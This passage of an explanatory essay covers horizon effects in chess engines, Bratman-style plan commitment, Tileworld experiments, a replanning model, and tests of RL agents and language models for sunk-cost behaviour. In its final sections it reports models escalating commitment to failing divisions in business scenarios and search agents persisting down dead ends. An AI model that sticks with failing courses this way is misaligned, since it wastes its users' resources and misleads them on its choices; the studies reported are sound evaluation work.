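A machine's shortcuts can produce errors that look very human. The best-known example is the horizon effect, which Berliner (1973) named in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. A traditional chess program searches a fixed number of plies ahead and scores each position it reaches, based mainly on the pieces each side has left. It then chooses the move that leads to the best score it can guarantee. The program is therefore an explicit maximiser, but it takes no account of anything that would happen beyond that depth.

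In Berliner's example, a black pawn is attacking White's bishop. The bishop can retreat, but Black will then advance another pawn and trap it. The program plays White and looks three plies ahead. After that it considers only captures, so that it doesn't stop in the middle of an exchange. It reasons as follows:

1. If the bishop retreats immediately, Black's pawn advance is the second ply. The program sees that it will lose the bishop and looks for something else.
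2. White can first push a different pawn to attack a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, which is about even. The program therefore expects Black to take the pawn, after which the bishop retreats. Black's trapping move would now be the fourth ply, and since it isn't a capture, the program doesn't consider it. The program concludes that it can save the bishop for the price of a pawn.
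3. White pushes the pawn and Black takes it. The program can now see two plies further into the game, and the bishop is in trouble again. This time it finds that its rook can take a black bishop. Black will recapture, and White's own bishop can then retreat. Giving up a rook for a bishop seems better than losing a bishop for nothing.
4. After these moves, Black can still trap the bishop.

If a pawn is worth 1, a bishop 3 and a rook 5, the program has given up 3 points and will lose the bishop anyway. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to a hopeless position.

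*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives an even clearer example, from an article Friedel first published in 1983. Black can win easily by letting White take a rook, but many programs of the time would sacrifice four pawns, one after another, to put off losing the rook, and so reach a draw. Checks are another common way to delay a loss. Robert Hyatt explained on a computer chess forum in 2006 that a player about to lose a queen can keep giving check, and because the opponent has to answer each one, the capture moves beyond the point where the program stops looking.

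A short planning horizon can lead an agent to behave in a way very similar to throwing good money after bad. Suppose an agent that plans only one month ahead is running a failing project. It can close the project and pay a cancellation fee of 30, or spend 5 to keep it going for another month. It compares a loss of 30 with a loss of 5, so it spends the 5. The next month it faces the same choice. After six months it has spent 30, and it still has to pay the fee of 30 to close the project.

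By the definitions used so far, this is escalation of commitment but not the sunk-cost effect. An agent that took over the project in the sixth month would also spend the 5. Likewise, a chess program given the position after the pawn sacrifice would still give up the rook, even if it had not made the sacrifice itself. Telling either agent to ignore its past losses would not help, because its calculation already leaves them out. Each agent needs a better forecast of what happens after the delay.

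A short horizon can also have the opposite effect. Berliner describes a position in which White has a pawn close to promotion. Two preparatory bishop moves would guarantee a new queen, but a program that searches only three plies ahead can't find this plan. It pushes the pawn immediately, which lets Black give up a knight for it and leaves White with a difficult ending. Berliner calls this the positive horizon effect. A short horizon can therefore make an agent persist too long or take a gain too early, whereas the sunk-cost effect only makes it more likely to continue.

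### How chess programs reduce the problem

Looking a little further ahead doesn't solve the problem. Richard Greenblatt's program from the 1960s checked its preferred line of play for another two plies before accepting it, which is enough to expose the pawn push in Berliner's example. But Berliner points out that this check can detect only threats that take one move to carry out.

Most programs vary how far ahead they search instead. Quiescence search continues until the position is quiet, which usually means that no worthwhile captures remain. *Quiescent Search* (2026) explains how a modern engine first scores the position as it stands and stops if the score is already good enough. Otherwise the engine tries captures, and accepts one only if it improves on that score. Programs can also search further after each check, so that giving check no longer pushes a loss beyond the point where the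 search stops.

These extensions can keep a search from ending. As UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) explains, captures have to end when the pieces run out, but checks can go on forever. One solution is to have each extension add only a fraction of a ply, so that the search always ends. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), adjusting the amount and type of extensions is an important part of developing a chess program.

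A more general method, the singular extension, requires no specific knowledge of chess. The program looks further when one move seems much better than all the others. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) introduced the method in ChipTest, which won the 1987 North American computer championship. ChipTest's developers believed that singular extensions were the main reason for its success, though people often attributed it to the program's speed. Chess Programming Wiki's *Singular Extensions* records that Stockfish adopted a restricted version in 2009.

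All these methods are heuristics for estimating the value of computation. They direct the program's effort to positions where looking further is more likely to change its choice, without calculating how likely that is. Berliner wanted to go further by applying the same rules throughout the search and recording what caused each loss, so that the program could check whether a move dealt with the cause. His program CAPS-II could regularly search ten plies deep and solve difficult tactical problems, but it didn't play good chess overall.

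Modern chess programs mostly kept the older design and improved its parts. According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), Stockfish now uses a neural network to score positions but still relies on alpha-beta search. Friedel says today's programs find the win in his rook example within a second or two.

Chess programs still have to stop searching somewhere. Some positions are fortresses, in which a player with fewer pieces can hold out indefinitely. These are difficult for a program because searching a few moves further shows only that nothing has changed yet. Stockfish's developers reported in 2026 that version 18 evaluated fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, and Stockfish 19 then won more than three times as many pairs of games against version 18 as it lost. Version 18, though far stronger than any human, was evidently still making mistakes that a better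 program could exploit.

### When a shortcut refers to past spending

A designed agent therefore needs rules for which options to consider, where to look further, and how to value outcomes beyond the point where it stops looking. It also needs a default for when further thought isn't worthwhile, which will often be to carry on with its current plan. None of these rules has to refer to past spending. An agent that carries on by default will treat a plan the same way whether it has cost a million or nothing.

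Limited computation usually gives an agent a reason to ignore past spending. An agent that compares only the differences between its options never needs to look up what it has already spent, and tracking past spending made planning much harder for the sophisticated agent in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

But past spending can be the easiest evidence about the future to obtain, as it was for the agent that had forgotten its reasons. Suppose an agent carries out jobs that usually cost 50 in total, and a customer cuts the payment to 20 when a job is partly done. The agent should finish the job if the remaining work will cost less than 20. To avoid inspecting the job, it assumes that the remaining cost is 50 minus what it has spent, so it finishes the job if it has already spent more than 30.

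This works well for ordinary jobs. But suppose two jobs will each cost 30 more to finish. One has gone smoothly and has cost 20 so far, while the other has run into trouble and has cost 45. The agent drops the smooth job but finishes the troubled one, losing 10. Since the two jobs have the same prospects, this is the sunk-cost effect. It occurs even though the agent has no dislike of waste and chooses the option it calculates to have the highest expected utility.

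Whether the designer should change the rule depends on the value of computation. Suppose that inspecting a job uses 1 unit of resources and would always reveal an overrun like this. If one in five of the jobs the agent is about to finish has overrun in this way, inspecting them all saves an average of 2 units per job and is worthwhile. If only one in 20 has, inspection saves an average of 0.5 units per job, which is less than it uses. Unless the agent can measure the remaining work with fewer resources, it then does better on average by keeping a rule that sometimes produces the sunk-cost effect.

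## How long an agent should keep a plan before reconsidering it

The earlier agent that overrated new projects never finished one unless it had a bonus for past work. Suppose a similar agent's projects each take five days and are worth 10 when finished. Every morning someone offers it a new project that looks worth 15 until the agent starts it. After one day's work, finishing the current project would yield 10 over four more days, or 2.5 a day. The new one seems to yield 15 over five days, or 3 a day, so the agent switches every morning.

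This agent doesn't need a bonus. If it finishes whatever it starts, it earns 10 every five days, or 2 a day. It also stays if it learns that new projects are really worth 10, because an offer then looks worth only 2 a day. Correcting the estimates is the better solution, since the agent can still leave for a project that is really worth more than 12. Staying would earn 12 in the five days that project would take: 10 from the current project and 2 from a day's progress on the next. An agent that always finished what it started would turn down even a project worth 50.

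The agent could also consider offers less often. After two days' work on a project, finishing it would take three more days and earn 10, or about 3.3 a day, which is more than the 3 a day that a new project seems to offer. An agent that considered offers only every other morning would therefore finish every project, although its estimates would be no better and it would still give no weight to past work. This agent does better by reconsidering half as often, even though reconsidering uses none of its time or resources.

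### Plans as a way to save thought

For most agents, thinking uses time and other resources, and the philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of planning around that fact. His *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of making each decision when it arises. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and people need to coordinate with each other and with their own other activities.

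In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. This rules out the afternoon limousine, so he only has to compare a cab with a bus.

Plans can save thought in this way only if people don't keep reopening them. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best at the moment, one that gives no reason to act if it turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this overlooks the effort of reopening a question. By the time people learn something new, they have usually arranged other plans around the original one and may have to rework those too.

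If someone plans to fly on Sunday and learns that he can't, he has to reconsider, because he can't rationally intend something he believes to be impossible. But if he plans to see a play and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, or hears about a string quartet playing elsewhere, reconsidering might change his mind and still not be worth the effort. He can then reasonably see the play, even though he would have chosen the concert if he had been deciding from scratch.

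A person usually can't tell whether reconsidering a plan is worthwhile without doing much of the thinking they want to avoid. Bratman answers that people mostly rely on habits. In his view, a habit of reconsidering or not reconsidering is reasonable if it serves the person's desires well enough in the long run, and keeping a plan is reasonable if it results from such a habit. He limits this defence to cases in which the person doesn't stop to deliberate, because he doesn't want to recommend a kind of rule-worship. But he conjectures that the limit may be unnecessary when we design an artificial planner. This conjecture fits the idea of bounded optimality.

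### A filter for distracting options

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this theory into an outline for an artificial agent. It works roughly as follows:

1. One part of the program looks for ways to carry out the agent's existing plans. Another looks for opportunities and threats as the agent's beliefs change. Both propose options.
2. A filter checks whether each option is compatible with the existing plans. The agent deliberates about the compatible ones.
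3. The agent ignores incompatible options unless they meet a condition that overrides the filter. It then weighs the option against the plan it conflicts with.

The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation. It might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place, even if that check is sometimes wrong.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan because of an incompatible option, and bold when it ignores such an option. They illustrate both with Rosie, an imaginary robot that sets out with a new picture tube to replace the one in a faulty computer terminal.

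| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, repair is only slightly better and the comparison takes too long |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the plan stays the same |
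| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Ignores it | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | Ignores it | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would delay important work | Ignores it | Yes |

In the last case, an observer would see a robot install the worse of two tubes. Bratman and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in a well-designed agent, because finding out that the other tube is better would take more effort than the improvement justifies.

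No agent can get all such cases right. If Rosie could tell in advance exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, Rosie could make the change without deliberating. Any test quick enough to be useful will sometimes be wrong, and making it less sensitive reduces wasted deliberation but causes Rosie to miss more opportunities. The right balance depends on what is at stake. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there may be an alternative to replacing one. If two replacement tubes are almost identical, Rosie should probably stick with the one already chosen.

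Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, emphasises that the filter is useful only when deliberation takes a lot of effort. If an agent can easily compare all its options, it might as well do so every time. He thinks this is possible in some highly constrained tasks, but not in open-ended ones such as completing a half-written script. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can check with almost no effort. For example, Rosie might look up the price of a tube without working out the overall value of each repair.

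### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

The 1988 paper didn't specify when an option should override the filter. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for comparing strategies, in which a robot on a grid earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes appear unpredictably as it works. In this version of the filter, the agent considers a hole that is incompatible with its current plan only if the hole is worth more than the current target by some fixed number of points. Raising this number makes the agent bolder. Cariani points out that a rule based only on points can miss useful opportunities, such as a less valuable hole that the agent could fill with a short detour.

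Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler Tileworld and based reconsideration on time. Their bold agent completed its current plan before considering another, while their cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick. A third agent reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents when it changed very fast. Performance also depended on how much information the agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

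Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), compared bold and cautious agents in a similar world. The grid was 20 squares wide, and an agent earned 10 points for each hole it reached. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 ticks, so there would have been about four holes at a time if the agent had filled none. The experimenters varied two things:

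- the rate of change, from 1 to 80, which is how fast the world's clock runs relative to the agent's;
- the planning cost, which is the number of time steps the agent needs to make a plan (0, 1, 2 or 4).

They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps and measured each agent's effectiveness, which is the points it scored divided by the points it could have scored. When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective at low rates of change, but the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of about 28. At that rate, the shortest-lived holes last for about nine of the agent's steps, which is also the average distance between two squares on the grid. A bold agent may then spend much of its time walking towards holes that no longer exist.

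It is less clear why the bold agent did better in slow worlds when planning took no time. Time wasted on thinking could explain why a cautious agent did worse in Kinny and Georgeff's similar result, but it can't explain this one. The agents' method of choosing a target may have been too simple. They always chose the nearest hole, without considering how long it would last or what they would do next. Applying a crude method more often can make an agent do worse, as it did for the agent with the five-day projects. Schut and Wooldridge didn't test this explanation.

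When a plan took four steps to make, the cautious agent was the worst affected. It planned for four steps, moved one and then planned again, so it spent four-fifths of its time standing still. A bold agent with a nine-step walk ahead of it would spend only four of 13 steps planning.

### Agents that decide when to reconsider

Since neither extreme is best in every world, Schut and Wooldridge also built an agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. It treats deliberation as one more action and deliberates only when it expects this to be better than the next step of its plan, which is an application of the value of computation. In Tileworld they reduced this to a very simple rule. Let $d$ be the distance to the hole the agent is heading for, $\bar d$ its average distance to all squares on the grid, and $m$ the number of holes it estimates have appeared since it last deliberated. It reconsiders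 when

$$d > \frac{\bar d}{m}.$$

If the average distance is 10 steps and the agent estimates that two new holes have appeared, it reconsiders its plan only when its target is more than five steps away.

The agent therefore tends to become harder to distract as it approaches its target. This could look like the sunk-cost effect, but the rule depends on the distance left, not the distance already walked. Time spent walking makes the agent more likely to reconsider, because more holes will have appeared in the meantime.

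When planning took no time, this agent was more effective than both the bold and the cautious agents at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge count this as a success. That is reasonable for a robot that uses fuel, but their score did not penalise moves.

Their agent also abandoned its plans earlier when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that the world changes more while the agent is planning, so it needs to replan sooner. But slow planning also gives an agent a reason to reconsider less often, because each reconsideration takes more time. Their general model subtracts a penalty for the time spent deliberating, but the rule they used in Tileworld leaves it out. The result therefore describes how this rule behaves, and is weak evidence that an agent ought to reconsider more often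 when planning is slow.

The experimenters also told the agent how fast holes appeared, which a designer often won't know. They suggest that future agents could learn this. Cariani objects that the rule uses two arbitrary features of the world and ignores others, such as the value of each hole. Ignoring value didn't matter in this experiment, where every hole was worth 10, but it would in most other settings.

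### When changing plans costs something

An agent may have to pay to change its plan even if thinking about the change is free. For example, a workshop makes product A, which earns 10 a day. Product B would earn 12 a day, but refitting the machines would cost 15. With five days left before the workshop closes, switching would bring in only 10 more, so the workshop should stay with A. With ten days left, switching would bring in 20 more, which exceeds the cost of refitting, so it should switch.

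A workshop with machines already fitted for B should make B in both cases. As with the opera ticket, the choice should depend on what each workshop has now, regardless of how it got it.

An agent also has to consider whether it will want to switch back. Suppose B earns 6 more than A today and refitting costs 5, so switching gains 1. Tomorrow, the workshop's last day, there is a 3/4 chance that A will earn 6 more than B and a 1/4 chance of the reverse. If the workshop switches today, there is a 3/4 chance that it will pay another 5 to switch back tomorrow. If it stays with A, there is only a 1/4 chance that it will pay 5 to switch tomorrow. Switching today therefore raises tomorrow's expected refitting cost by 2.5, which is more than the 1 it gains today, so the workshop should stay with A.

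### Repairing, replanning or abandoning

Tewari's *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, a preprint dated November 2026, models an agent that discovers partway through a plan that some of its planned actions no longer work. The agent can repair the plan, make a new one or give up the goal.

In the model, damage is the share of the remaining plan that the agent has to check again, including every action that depends on a broken one, so it varies with the plan's structure. If 30 actions each depend on the one before, a random failure affects 15.5 of them on average, or 52% of the plan. If the same actions form three independent chains of ten, the average is 5.5, or 18%.

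Repair gets more expensive as the damage increases, and the repaired plan gets worse compared with the best new one. A new plan costs the same however much damage there is, but it usually changes more actions. This can be a problem for people who have approved the old plan or arranged their work around it, so the model charges a price $\sigma$ for each changed action. For damage $d$, the advantage of repairing over replanning is

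$$[c_P - c_R(d)] - \Delta(d) + \sigma\,[D_P - D_R(d)].$$

Here $c_P$ and $c_R(d)$ are the costs of making a new plan and repairing the old one, $\Delta(d)$ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the new one, and $D_P$ and $D_R(d)$ are the numbers of actions that each option changes. The advantage of repairing over replanning shrinks as the damage $d$ increases, so the agent should repair below some threshold of damage and replan above it. If making a new plan is worth less than giving up, the agent should repair light damage and abandon the goal when the damage is heavier.

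The table applies Tewari's baseline figures to a plan with 30 remaining actions. The best new plan is worth 40, and giving up is worth 30. Making the new plan lowers utility by 3 and changes 24 actions.

| Price per changed action | Repair if damage is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | Replan |
| 0.25 | 65% | Replan |
| 0.5 | 64% | Abandon |

At the highest price, a new plan is worth only 40 − 3 − 12 = 25, so the agent is better off giving up than replanning.

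Language models are making new plans easier to produce, so Tewari considers what happens as $c_P$ approaches zero. In the formula, replanning then takes no effort, while repairing still takes some and produces a worse plan. The only reason left to repair the old plan is $\sigma$, the penalty on changes, which represents other parties' reliance on that plan. If $\sigma$ is also zero, the agent should replan after every disturbance. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $c_P = 0$, the agent in the table should repair damage of up to about 48%.

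This result fits with Bratman's two reasons for having plans, which are that they save thought and help with coordination. When planning takes little effort, the first reason is weaker but the second still holds. Tewari notes that Cushing and Kambhampati argued informally in 2005 that the usual reasons for preserving a plan arise from the presence of other agents.

But replanning has to be reliable, as well as using few resources. In the basic model, the agent knows what a new plan is worth, and replanning always finds the best one available. Tewari also considers a planner that sometimes fails, which has the same effect as increasing the resources needed to plan. Neither version describes an agent that overrates new plans, like the one with the five-day projects. Reducing the resources needed to replan could make things worse for such an agent, because it would have more opportunities to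 abandon a good plan for one that only looked better.

The agent doesn't always have to repair or replan. In a version of the model with repeated disturbances, a plan can keep working but become less efficient. If an outdated plan will waste 2 a day for the remaining four days and any revision would use up 10, the agent should keep the plan, even though it wouldn't choose it if starting again. Economists call this kind of persistence hysteresis. Each repair is also assumed to make the plan more awkward to run, and Tewari calls the accumulated effect patch debt. After many repairs, the agent becomes more willing to discard the plan.

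In 22 of 25 simulated cases, more frequent disturbances made the agent tolerate more damage before acting. Tewari suggests this is because a repaired plan won't last long. In Tileworld, by contrast, agents that reconsidered more often had the advantage when the environment changed faster. The results are compatible because the Tileworld agent was looking for better targets and could change direction without penalty, while Tewari's agent already had a measure of how bad its plan was and was penalised for changing it. How often an agent should check its plan is therefore a separate question from how readily it should change it.

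Tewari proves the main results mathematically and checks them with a separate program. The largest check covered 3,946 randomly generated cases at 401 levels of damage and found no violations. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't show that real agents have costs like those in the model. Tewari ran no experiments on working agents and estimated none of the model's parameters from data.

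Some published experiments support one assumption, that repairing a plan changes less of it than replanning does. Tewari cites a 2006 study by Fox and colleagues in which repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions in one set of planning problems, while replanning changed 66.0%. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the paper's themes. Readers can check the proofs, but the practical advice needs testing by people without that financial interest.

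### How to recognise persistence based on past spending

An agent can have good reasons to keep a plan that don't involve the amount it has spent. These reasons are easy to confuse with the sunk-cost effect, because an agent that has spent more on a project often has less work left, and may face higher cancellation fees or have more people relying on it.

Two identical robots are building identical sheds. Each has three days of work left, would receive the same payment for finishing and would pay the same fee for leaving. One has worked for two days. The other has worked for nine because a flood destroyed its first attempt, but both expect the rest to go smoothly. If the robots consider only the remaining work and the cost of leaving, they will make the same choice. If the second robot turns down a better job that the first accepts, and nothing else differs, it is showing the sunk-cost effect.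 The agent in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which has a penalty for quitting, could behave like this.

An experimenter could also keep past spending fixed and change one of the other quantities. A robot that considers switching costs should become more willing to abandon its plan if the cancellation fee falls, and one that considers other people's reliance should become more willing if nobody needs the shed by a certain date.

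A robot that always finishes what it starts would respond to none of these changes. It would act the same after two days of work as after nine, so it wouldn't show the sunk-cost effect in this comparison. But it would still finish the shed if the customer cancelled the payment. To prevent this, its designer would have to add an override to the rule, and the override should depend on what finishing the shed is now worth, not on how many days the robot has already worked.

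## What trained AI systems do after investing in a failing course

Developers usually train today's AI agents rather than giving them a utility function and having them calculate which action maximises it. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. A language model learns to predict mostly human-written text, and further training makes some kinds of answer more likely.

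Experiments on trained AI systems show what habits learning produces, not whether an explicit utility maximiser would honour sunk costs. Those habits aren't obvious in advance, since human writing includes many people who sat through operas because they had paid for the tickets, as well as many textbooks that warn against doing so.

### Agents trained on reward

Foraging animals have to decide when to leave a place where food is running out. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents on a virtual version of this problem. Each agent moved around a flat world with two patches. It earned a reward for every step inside a patch, but the reward shrank by about 1% a step. Entering one patch restored the other to its full value, and travelling between them earned nothing.

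An agent that values all rewards equally should leave a patch when the next step there would yield less than its average reward per step, counting travel steps. Biologists call this the marginal value theorem. Suppose a patch yields 10 on the first step, 9 on the second and so on, and a fresh patch is five steps away. An agent that leaves after six steps collects 45 every 11 steps, or about 4.1 per step. A seventh step would yield only 4, so the agent should leave after the sixth. If the next patch were ten steps away, it should stay for eight steps.

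The trained agents stayed longer when the patches were further apart, as the theorem recommends, but on average they left 15.8 steps too late. A simpler explanation than attachment to a patch is that the agents discounted future rewards, which the theorem doesn't allow for. In the example, if each step of delay takes a tenth off a reward's value, the best time to leave is after seven steps instead of six, because the next reward in the patch is immediate and the fresh patch is five steps away. When Wispinski and colleagues took each agent's discount rate into account, the average delay fell to 0.9 steps, which could easily be due to chance.

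Training on reward can therefore teach an agent to abandon a declining course at about the right time, without anyone programming the rule. The task made this fairly easy, because each patch's colour showed its current reward and the agent didn't have to remember how long it had been there.

It also didn't test for the sunk-cost effect, since a longer stay always meant a lower reward. A researcher could separate time spent from reward by starting some agents in a half-depleted patch and comparing them with agents that had depleted a patch to the same level themselves. If the second group then stayed longer, that might be the sunk-cost effect. The researcher would still have to allow for selection, as with the rats that waited for food, because the same agent left identical patches at different times.

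### Business decisions on paper

Most experiments on language models use written scenarios. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, in which people put the most money into a failing division if they had chosen it. The study ran 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

In the first study, the model played a financial executive who gave 10 million dollars to one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over the next five years and divided another 20 million between the two. In half of the trials, a predecessor had made the first choice instead. The table shows how much of the 20 million went, on average, to the division that received the original money, with 500 trials in each cell.

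| Who made the first choice | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65M | $14.41M |
| A predecessor | $5.18M | $14.19M |

The model responded mainly to the division's results, which is reasonable. After bad results, it gave about half a million dollars less to a division it had chosen itself than to one it had not chosen, the reverse of the human pattern. The difference is small but too consistent to be chance.

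However, responsibility may not be the cause. Only the model that made the first choice was told that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement, which might make it more cautious. The original investment was 10 million dollars in every trial, so the study can't show whether the amount spent matters.

In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed a second. After bad results, it never endorsed putting more money into the same division, and it endorsed moving the money to the other division in only 12.6% of trials. After good results, it apparently endorsed switching away from the successful division in 85.8% of trials and staying with it in 5.6%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the first study, where the model gave a successful division most of the money.

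In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing division before making a decision. They escalated their commitment to the division in 46.2% of trials when one was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals.

This result would worry anyone who hopes agents will correct each other, but there are two reasons to doubt it. Every trial involved a bad result and a division the models were responsible for, so the study has no control condition. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues give the average share of money for one division as 0.462 in the hierarchy and 0.992 between equals, the same digits as the escalation rates. The two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487. At least one of these figures must be wrong. Two models that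 have to agree might well settle on the existing plan, but this study doesn't establish this.

In the fourth study, the model played a vice-president who had championed one division for over two decades, was going through a divorce, and had a child's college fees to pay. It had $50 million to divide and gave an average of 68.95% to the failing division. In 97.45% of trials, it gave that division at least 60%. In the first study, the model gave about 23% of the money to a failing division that it had chosen.

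But the vice-president also held stock options tied to the failing division. If the options gain value when the division receives money, funding it may be in the vice-president's interest even if the company loses. Gwern gave a similar explanation for Concorde. The prompt also told the model to think about its legacy and described it as a leader confronting sunk costs.

Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, not with the same decision without the personal details, so they can't tell which detail made the difference. The study shows that a role can strongly affect what the model does with the money, but it is much weaker evidence that the model gives weight to past spending.

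### Tests across many models and scenarios

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases, including escalation of commitment. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a management decision that differed only in the part meant to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, for example, both versions ask how much of a budget to allocate, but one first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Another language model filled in the details for 200 scenarios, which produced 30,000 tests.

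They report evidence of every bias in at least some of the models. That standard is easy to meet, and their scoring makes it hard to tell how strong a bias is. Apart from a scaling constant, the score is the difference between the two answers' distances from a reference answer, divided by the larger distance. So if one answer matches the reference exactly, the score is the same whether the other is one point away or six.

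A more recent experiment found almost no effect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, descriptions of failing projects with and without a sentence about earlier investment. The prompts varied in whether they named the psychological experiment or presented the decision as a routine task, whether they used a textbook business case or an invented project, and which personality they assigned to the model. This made 12 combinations, with 160 responses each. In nine of them, the sentence about earlier investment made no difference to how often the model continued. In the other three, the difference was at most 1.9 percentage points. Bose puts the human effect at about 35 points.

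Naming the sunk-cost experiment in the prompt did not lead the model to imitate the effect it had read about. Naming the experiment did lead to imitation in another of Bose's tests, based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer before the participant replies. The model never went along with the group when the prompt didn't mention Asch's experiment, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named it. Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

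The main weakness of Bose's test is that the text given to the model described continuing as having poor prospects and abandoning the project as more cost-effective. This could hide a moderate bias. For example, an agent like the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model might have spent 20 and behave as if quitting cost a tenth of that. It will continue if doing so loses less than 2, but if continuing would lose 10, it will quit, as an unbiased agent would. An experimenter can detect its bias only by offering choices in which continuing is slightly worse than stopping.

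Bose's result therefore counts against a bias strong enough to override clear advice, but not against a weaker one. The human figure comes from other studies with different wording, so the 35-point gap isn't based on a direct comparison. Bose also tested only one model on sunk costs, using one textbook case and one invented case.

### Search agents with a dead end behind them

An agent at work normally has to discover for itself that its approach is failing. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied this with questions that an agent could answer only by searching. They created 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and organisations. One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead step by step to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. A second chain of documents starts with the organising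 committee and leads to a wrong answer, Meridian Analytics.

Before the agent started, Xiao and Yu inserted a record of ten searches into its context, written as if the agent had made them. In the dead-end version, the searches followed the wrong chain. In the neutral version, they concerned documents unrelated to either chain, but the record had the same format and nearly the same length. The agent could then search or open documents 12 more times. Xiao and Yu counted it as switching if at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents that helped with the right approach. The table shows how often each model switched.

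| Model | No history | Neutral history | Dead-end history |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-Next | 100% | 87.0% | 23.5% |

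Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead end than after the neutral history. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points in seven of them and 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next. The length of the history does not explain the drop, because the neutral history was about as long. Most of the models still switched most of the time.

Xiao and Yu call this their sunk-cost test, but both histories contain ten searches, so the comparison shows that the subject of the earlier searches matters, not whether their number does. Their shorter histories, with two and five dead-end searches, test the effect of number. Qwen3-Next was already switching much less after two. In the other models, switching fell only a little or not at all as the dead end grew longer. Even a steady fall would be ambiguous, since a longer history also contains more text about the wrong chain.

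An agent might follow the wrong chain because it expects to find the answer there. The dead-end history contains names to look up and an organisation that could be mistaken for the answer, while the neutral history contains no leads. A good forecaster would treat ten fruitless searches as a reason to try something else. An agent that kept going because it still expected to find the answer would be forecasting badly, but it would not be giving weight to the effort already spent.

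Imitation is another possible explanation. A language model learns to continue text in the way it has been going, and ten searches in the same direction are a strong pattern. The prompt also told the agent to continue its investigation "from where you left off", which it could have taken literally as an instruction to keep pursuing the dead end. In either case, the agent would be following a pattern or an instruction, not trying to recover the effort it had already spent.

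In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu gave the agents short notes on the same dead-end work, described either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's. They found no clear difference in any of ten models, which helps to rule out attachment to one's own work as a motive. The ten included Claude Fable 5, which they left out of the main comparison because its safety filter blocks invented tool histories. Qwen3-Next switched 8 percentage points less often after work described as someone else's, but this could be chance.

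People are often more likely to honour a sunk cost when they feel responsible for it, so the result is evidence against anything like a wish to justify one's own choices. It isn't evidence against a general rule about waste, because other people's work can be wasted too. The comparison would also miss a difference in any model that nearly always switched, whichever description it read.

In an exploratory version, the agents did the dead-end work themselves instead of being given an invented history. The experimenters rigged the first five searches to favour the wrong chain. Qwen3-Next reached a sixth search in only 25 of 200 trials, and it switched chains in 24 of them. Its persistence after an invented history may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat its own work, though these 25 trials are a small and probably unusual selection. Among trials that got past the rigged searches,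 Claude Haiku 4.5 switched in about half, and the other models switched in at least 77%. This version had no neutral comparison, so it can't show whether the dead-end work made the agents less likely to switch.

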